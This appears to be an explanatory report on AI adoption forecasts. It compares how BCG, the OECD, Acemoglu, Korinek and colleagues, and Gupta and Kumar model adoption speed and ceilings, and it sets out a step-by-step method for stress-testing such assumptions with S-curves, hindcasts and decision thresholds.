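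BCG discloses the most of the three. Its curve for Britain has a κ of 0.399 and a ceiling of 90.8 percent, both based on the spread of the internet. Adoption rises from 8 percent of firms in 2026 to about 76 percent in 2036, with a 10-to-90 time of 11 years. BCG chose the internet because it spread through software and changes in how businesses worked, without much new physical equipment. But BCG used World Bank data, whose usual internet measure counts people rather than firms. The curve therefore has firms adopting a demanding form of AI use at the speed people went online.

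BCG started from 8 percent instead of 35 to count only use that raises productivity. The low start raises the result, though it looks cautious, because the formula multiplies by the change in adoption. Starting from 35 percent, the same curve would reach 88 percent in 2036, a rise of 53 points instead of 68, and the gain in that year would be about a fifth smaller. The gains would arrive sooner, however, so the total over ten years would be about 7 percent larger.

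BCG's three scenarios add 0.3 to 0.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, but they all use the same adoption curve. They differ in how many industries go beyond off-the-shelf tools to systems built for their own work, and in how much those industries gain. If κ were halved, adoption would reach only 38 percent by 2036, and the range would fall to about 0.13 to 0.35 points.

The highest scenario also requires the kind of custom projects that consultants help install, and some of BCG's evidence on gains comes from its own cases. But BCG assumes no progress beyond current AI and says its model "is not a GDP forecast". An earlier BCG scenario for robot diffusion, which Acemoglu and Restrepo borrowed, proved far too fast for the United States.

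### AI companies and expert panels

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios come from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI. The paper prints the values chosen for 2030, so readers can dispute them. Rapid adoption would please Anthropic's investors, but forecasts of mass job losses could bring regulation, so it's unclear which speed would serve the company best. AI companies' own records of how customers use their products are harder to check, because outsiders can't read the conversations.

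Expert panels often supply no adoption curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents each made their own judgement of adoption speed. Nobody can inspect those judgements, and readers can check the growth forecasts only as the years pass. Panel members may also have public positions to defend, whether as economists known for caution or AI researchers known for bold predictions.

The table shows what a reader can find out about five of these curves without paying.

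| Supplier | Starting level | κ | Ceiling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Not given | Not given | Not given | Electric motors and personal computers |
| Santaniello and Moroz | Not given | Not given | Not given | 80 percent of possible uses by 2040 |
| BCG | 8% of firms | 0.399 | 90.8% | Britain's adoption of the internet |
| Gupta and Kumar, Bay Area | Midpoint in early 2024 | 0.85 | 92% | Judgement between two limits |
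| Korinek and colleagues | 10% of affected work | 0.23 to 0.74, implied | 100%, implied | Values chosen for 2030 |

### Why separate forecasts agree

Forecasts that share a source also share its errors. Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD's slow path all use the 23 percent figure. If the right figure were 46 percent, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would rise from 0.66 to about 1.3 percent, Arnon's gain by 2035 from 1.5 to about 3 percent, and the OECD's slow estimate from 0.25 to about 0.5 points a year. All three forecasts would be too low for the same reason, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

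A standard formula shows how much a set of forecasts is worth when their errors are related. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, together they are as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. Averaging more of them barely helps. Even a hundred would be worth only about two.

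The forecasts share much more than the 23 percent figure. BCG, Arnon, Aghion and Bunel, and the OECD economists all build on Acemoglu's calculation. Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD take their exposure figures from the same task ratings. Arnon and BCG estimate AI's benefits partly from the same trials in customer service, writing and programming. The OECD's slides take their electricity and computer curves from Goldman Sachs, so the OECD's slow path and the bank's own estimate rest partly on the same history. One of those slides shows the OECD's estimate beside Goldman Sachs's as if the two were independent.

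Forecasters also check their results against other published estimates. Santaniello and Moroz place their central case towards the cautious end of a range from about 1 to more than 12 percent, and BCG calls its estimates conservative compared with the OECD's. These comparisons help readers, but they may discourage forecasters from publishing a correct outlier.

Forecasts that assume similar adoption speeds can reach different results. BCG's curve puts British adoption at 64 percent in 2034, slightly above the roughly 60 percent on the OECD's fast path. Yet BCG's productivity range is lower than the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points for Britain, because BCG assumes less capable AI and smaller gains in most industries. A reader who compared only the results could wrongly conclude that BCG expected slower adoption.

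BCG's κ of 0.40 comes from the spread of the internet in Britain, while American surveys of AI itself give values between 0.31 and 0.50. The surveys cover only about a year, and the internet may be a poor model for AI. But their agreement counts for more because the data are separate, so an error in one would not have caused the same error in the other.

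## How to stress-test an adoption assumption

A reader can use a spreadsheet and a forecast's published inputs to work out how much the result depends on the adoption assumption. The test has seven steps, each of which guards against a different mistake.

### Name the unit and split the figure

Suppose a forecaster expects AI adoption to reach 40 percent in 2031. The reader first needs to know whether this means 40 percent of firms, workers, tasks or hours. The reader then needs to split the figure into a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, because different evidence bears on each. Surveys measure current adoption, and repeated surveys show how fast it is growing. The ceiling depends on what AI will be able to do and what firms will let it do.

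Different combinations of assumptions can produce the same 40 percent. If adoption is 10 percent in 2026 and everyone will eventually adopt, κ has to be 0.36, and adoption reaches 80 percent in 2036. If only half will ever adopt, κ has to be 0.55, and adoption is 49 percent in 2036. If adoption doesn't reach 10 percent until 2028 but everyone will eventually adopt, κ has to be 0.60, and adoption is 93 percent in 2036.

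### Fit several curves to the early data

Suppose surveys put adoption at 5 percent in year 0 and 8 percent in year 2. A logistic curve can pass through both points with a ceiling of either 100 percent or 20 percent.

| Year | Adoption with a 100% ceiling (κ = 0.25) | Adoption with a 20% ceiling (κ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 13.1% |
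| 10 | 39% | 18% |
| 20 | 89% | 20% |

In year 3 the curves differ by less than half a percentage point, while the Census Bureau's figures for AI sometimes move by more than a point in two weeks. The curve with the lower ceiling also has the higher κ, so a forecaster should take both values from the same fit. Combining a κ of 0.35 with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 63 percent in year 10, which matches neither curve.

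Fitting software usually reports only one of these curves, and its ceiling is often too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured how estimates from the Bass model change as adoption data accumulates. Marketing researchers use this S-curve model to forecast sales, assuming that some people adopt on their own and others imitate existing users. Across twelve innovations, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling on adoption by about 5 percent and lowered the estimated strength of imitation by about 10 percent. The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly,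 so a wrong model wasn't the cause. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and the estimated strength of imitation 30 percent too high.

The bias is larger when less of the curve is visible. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 logistic paths with known ceilings and fitted curves to their early years. When adoption had reached 5 percent of the ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 40 percent of the true one. The forecasts followed the true path up to about 20 percent adoption and then fell behind. The bias disappeared only once 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible. A common alternative fitting method raised the median to 70 percent of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

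Wagenvoort's estimates of κ were about right on average, unlike the imitation estimates in the 1997 study. But the simulated forecasters had 50 yearly observations, far more than anyone has for generative AI. With 20 noisier observations, Wagenvoort's estimates were biased too.

Forecasters can't simply raise every fitted ceiling to compensate. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the direction of the drift depends on whether the true curve is skewed towards early or late adoption. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), estimates for home solar panels drifted the opposite way from the 1997 result and settled only after installations had peaked.

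*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that all early data come from early users, a problem that better statistics can't solve. If the people who adopt later behave differently, the early data may be no help in predicting when growth will slow or where it will stop. For example, how quickly software companies adopt AI may be of little use in predicting how quickly bakeries will.

A quarter of American firms use AI, but that is a quarter of the way up the adoption curve only if every firm will eventually adopt it. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that AI is past the early stage, when fitted curves are unreliable. It is safer to fit a separate curve for each plausible ceiling on adoption and carry all of them through the forecast.

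### Vary the inputs separately, then together

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs deserve attention, but it can badly understate the total uncertainty. The MIT Stone Center's comparison lists the inputs that separate Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain from Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent. Switching a single input in Acemoglu's estimate to Aghion and Bunel's value raises the gain to 2.0 percent for exposure, 1.4 percent for adoption, 1.0 percent for cost savings and 0.7 percent for the labour share. Adding all four increases to Acemoglu's figure gives only 3.1 percent. The rest of the gap appears only when the inputs change together, because the formula multiplies them.

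The next step is to assign probabilities to possible values of the inputs. Suppose the long-run gain is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent, κ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.60, and adoption starts at 5 percent of its ceiling. There are four possible results after ten years.

| Case | TFP gain after 10 years | Probability if the inputs are independent | Probability if they tend to move together |
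|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, small gain | 0.4% | 25% | 40% |
| Slow, large gain | 1.0% | 25% | 10% |
| Fast, small gain | 2.7% | 25% | 10% |
| Fast, large gain | 6.3% | 25% | 40% |
| Average | | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and here it is 5.3 if the inputs are independent. A variance-based sensitivity measure gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned one input's true value. A forecaster who learned the speed would expect an average gain of either 0.7 or 4.5 percent. The variance between those two averages is 3.6, so speed accounts for 69 percent of the total. Learning the long-run gain instead would put the average at 1.6 or 3.7 percent, which accounts for about a fifth. The remaining tenth comes from the two inputs acting together. A forecaster with one month for research should therefore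 use it to study speed.

Speed and capability probably move together. AI that can finish whole jobs gives firms more reason to install it and can do more of the installation itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues as likely driven by AI systems that improve themselves, and such systems would presumably also be easier to adopt. In the last column of the table, the chance of a 6.3 percent gain rises from 25 to 40 percent. Speed now accounts for 86 percent of the variance and the long-run gain for 64 percent. The shares overlap and sum to more than 100 percent because learning one input also gives information about the other.

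The Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar calculation to its survey. Differences between rapid and slower AI progress accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance in economists' and AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2050. Most of the rest came from uncertainty and disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. The share due to AI progress was small partly because respondents thought rapid progress unlikely and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. It would be much larger for someone who expects rapid progress to add ten points.

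A range like McKinsey's, which sets every input to its extreme, doesn't show how likely its ends are. If each of four inputs has a 10 percent chance of reaching its "fast" value, the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they always move together. Korinek and colleagues say they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so the middle one isn't necessarily the most likely.

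### Run the method on an older technology

For a simple hindcast, suppose a forecaster in 1989 knew that a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and that 37 percent did in 1989. The task is to predict the shares for 1993 and 1997, which turned out to be 47 percent and about 50 percent.

| Method | Forecast for 1993 | Forecast for 1997 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
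| Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | 48% | 59% | 5 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 60% | 45% | 51% | 2 |
| Straight line | 47% | 56% | 3 |
| No change | 37% | 37% | 12 |

The curve with a 60 percent ceiling did best, but nobody in 1989 had a good reason to choose 60, since the slowdown in growth came after 1993. A fair hindcast uses only what the forecaster could have known and includes simple alternatives for comparison. Here the straight line did better than the logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, list selective data, ad hoc assumptions and curves fitted too closely to the past among the common faults of technology forecasts.

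The largest published test gives some grounds for optimism. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, using a slightly lopsided S-curve and combining each technology's early data with what is typical of the others. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, sometimes decades ahead. With that margin of error, a forecast of 40 percent adoption would be compatible with anything from 20 to 80 percent.

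A live forecast would probably do worse, because the researchers chose the curve's shape using complete data on the same technologies. They also started each forecast when the technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling, a point that nobody can identify at the time. For example, they estimate that solar power is now anywhere between 0.3 and 14 percent of its ceiling.

Choosing a curve because it fits the past well is also risky. At the Santa Fe Institute, Doyne Farmer presented an earlier version of the analysis that covered 47 technologies and used a different S-curve, the Gompertz. When he and his colleagues tested that curve's forecasts on the larger set of technologies, they were much too low.

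*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) divides the growth of wind and solar power into phases and measures the typical speed of each. In hindcasts, this method predicted growth better than either recent trends or fitted S-curves, and peak growth in the leading countries was a reliable upper bound for the world. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, also bases its forecast on the paths of countries that adopted early. The equivalent for AI would be to use the fastest growth in adoption among software companies as an upper limit for slower industries.

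Forecasts of when work will be automated are harder to evaluate. Gupta and Kumar write that economists' predictions of job losses have been "directionally right but temporally wrong". The rank correlation between their scores and employment changes from 2023 to 2024 was −0.04, essentially zero. Data for 2025 appear to fit their scores better. Employment in finance, law and business support fell by an average of 0.6 percent over the year to the second quarter, while healthcare employment grew by 3.6 percent. But this compares three industries with only one, which had other reasons to grow.

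### Swap the analogy and the definition

BCG's forecast assumes AI will spread among British firms as the internet did, and puts adoption at 76 percent in 2036. With the same start and ceiling, adoption that year would be 33 percent if AI spread like American cash machines (κ = 0.18) and 26 percent if it spread like electric motors (κ = 0.14). A reader who thinks the internet is the best match should be able to explain why the other two are worse.

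Changing the definition of adoption can matter as much. The table below extends the past year's growth in four American measures, using the same ceilings as before, 100 percent for firms and workers and 10 percent for hours saved.

| Measure | Latest reading | Extended to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI at all | 45% | 87% |
| Firms using AI | 25% | About 80% |
| Workers using generative AI daily | 12% | About 45% |
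| Work hours saved | 2.2% | 6 to 7% |

S-curves fitted to the same data can give dramatically different forecasts. Modis (2007) found this after fitting one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its running total. Modis chose between the forecasts by judging how far through its life the company was, which the curves could not determine.

### Find the speed that would change the decision

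Forecasters often try to estimate κ precisely when the person using the forecast only needs to know whether it is above some value. Suppose the town of 100,000 workers, where firms will eventually automate 35,000 jobs' worth of work, has training centres that can handle 4,000 people a year, and the council is considering another one. At the peak, firms displace 35,000 × κ/4 workers a year, which exceeds 4,000 if κ is above 0.46, or equivalently if the 10-to-90 time is under 9.6 years.

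The council can now ask whether AI will spread faster than that, which is a much easier question. The American measures have 10-to-90 times of 9 to 14 years, so the answer is uncertain and further research on speed is worth paying for. If the town could already train 8,000 people a year, only a 10-to-90 time below 4.8 years would matter. All current measures are well above that, so the council could move on to other questions.

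The decision also depends on costs. If the new centre costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of losses in the fast case and none in the slow one, it is worth building if the chance of the fast case is above 40 percent.

### Write down what would change the forecast

It is better to decide which results would count against a forecast before the data arrive, because forecasters who wait can usually explain away a bad result. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in October 2026. The table shows three possible paths from there.

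| Continuation | October 2027 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, same speed (κ = 0.50) | 35% | 80% |
| Ceiling 100%, growth slows (κ = 0.30) | 31% | 59% |
| Ceiling 40% (κ = 0.84) | 31% | 40% |

A forecaster who believes the first row could commit to lowering the forecast if the average of three surveys around October 2027 is below 33 percent. But a low average would not show whether growth had slowed or was nearing a ceiling, and the two imply very different numbers for 2031. The forecaster therefore also needs a second measure, such as the rate among large firms. If that rate had stalled near its present 41 percent, the low ceiling would be more likely.

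The commitment should also cover changes in how the data are collected. The Census Bureau has already changed the term it uses for AI in its question, so part of any future change in measured adoption could come from the wording. One simple rule is to compare only answers to the same question and to start a new series whenever the question changes.

### The steps applied to one forecast

Gupta and Kumar forecast that 70.8 percent of the 236 occupations they studied would reach moderate risk from AI agents in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2027. They define adoption as how widely firms have deployed agents, but don't say whether this is a share of firms, tasks or hours. Their curve puts adoption at 46 percent in early 2024, yet in September 2023 only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI of any kind. The Bay Area was surely ahead of the country, but probably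 not by that much.

Varying one input at a time makes the forecast look robust. Gupta and Kumar report that changing κ by 20 percent in either direction changes adoption in 2027 by 5 percent or less. When they lower κ from 0.85 to 0.40, adoption falls by only 18 percent, but nearly all the occupations drop out of moderate risk because most scores lie just above the threshold.

The published distribution of scores shows roughly where the conclusion would change. Fewer than half the occupations would reach moderate risk if κ were below about 0.63, or if the curve's midpoint came eight months later than assumed. None would if the midpoint came more than about eighteen months later. Gupta and Kumar's evidence can't establish the midpoint that precisely, so the 70.8 percent figure is better read as one result from a very wide range.

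They did state a test in advance, which few forecasters do. They predicted that the rank correlation between their scores and employment changes would strengthen from −0.04 to below −0.15 in the next year's data, and named the occupations where the effect should be largest. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Within a region, changing κ raises or lowers every score in the same proportion, so the order stays the same. Passing the test would support their view of which occupations are vulnerable, but would be little evidence of how soon those occupations will be affected.

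### When past cases may not apply

Every step that relies on history assumes that AI resembles some earlier technology. The test by Wagenvoort and colleagues covers 120 technologies, but only ones that reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling, so it leaves out failures. None of the 120 could write the software needed to connect itself to a customer's systems, as AI agents can. A method that predicts the spread of canals and mobile phones well could therefore still be wrong about AI.

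Adoption forecasts can also be too low, as when official projections repeatedly underestimated solar power. Wagenvoort argues that fitting S-curves to early data helps explain such errors, and also offers this as a statistical reason for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

A claim that AI has no precedent can justify any adoption speed. A forecaster who takes the claim seriously can give it a probability and work out its consequences separately. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI follows history with a κ of 0.30, and a 20 percent chance that it spreads with a κ of 1. Starting from 10 percent, adoption after five years is 33 percent in the first case and 94 percent in the second. The average is 45 percent, which neither case predicts, so the forecaster should publish both figures with their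 probabilities.

On those probabilities, the new training centre isn't worth $4 million to the council. It would be worth that only in the fast case, because a κ of 1 is above the council's threshold of 0.46 and a κ of 0.30 is below it. The fast case has a 20 percent chance, and the centre would be worth building only if the council thought that chance was above 40 percent.
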